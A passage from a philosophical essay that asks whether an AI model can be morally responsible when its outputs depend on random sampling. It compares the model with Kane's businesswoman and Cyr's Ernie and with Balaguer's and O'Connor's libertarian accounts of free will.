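But the difference is smaller than it looks. Kane also describes the conflict as making the businesswoman's brain sensitive to tiny undetermined events in its neurons, and those neurons don't represent the assault either. The scores in a model similarly affect how much the random draw matters. If refusal has a probability of 0.999, only one draw in a thousand leads to anything else, but at 0.5, half of them do. The device always produces the same kind of noise, but conflicting reasons make the answer depend on it. Stronger reasons for one option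 also make the other less likely, since the probabilities must add up to 1.

Suppose a surgeon replaced the noise in the businesswoman's neurons with noise from a tiny quantum implant with the same statistical properties. Her desires would still conflict, and she would still be trying to do what she ended up doing. Kane holds that people need not control individual neurons, so it would be odd for him to excuse her because of where the noise came from. The more serious difference between her and the assistant is that her brain keeps working against the noise until it reaches a choice, whereas nothing in the assistant works against the last random draw, which the decoder simply applies. That is a reason to give the assistant more credit for a conclusion it reached through long reasoning than for one that depended on a single token.

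Where the draw comes from matters more to Balaguer, because he needs the undetermined events to be parts of the conscious choice. One could say that the choice consists of computing the scores, drawing a number and selecting a token. There is some reason to include the selection, since the scores would never become an answer without a decoder. But greedy decoding selects a token without random numbers, so this isn't a reason to include the draw. If the draw is a separate event just before the choice, it is an outside influence of the kind that Balaguer thinks destroys control.

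O'Connor's agent-causal account requires the agent itself to cause an intention. No sampler could supply this, because a random draw is just another event, however good the source of randomness.

Even the assistant that samples its reasoning and then follows its conclusion has a human counterpart, Cyr's undetermined Ernie, whom many people may excuse. Cyr stipulates that chance affects what comes to Ernie's mind whenever he deliberates, including before the act Diana wants. Anyone who still thinks Ernie isn't responsible must think that undetermined considerations are not enough for responsibility. The developer also influences the assistant's considerations, because her training set the probability that each would come up.
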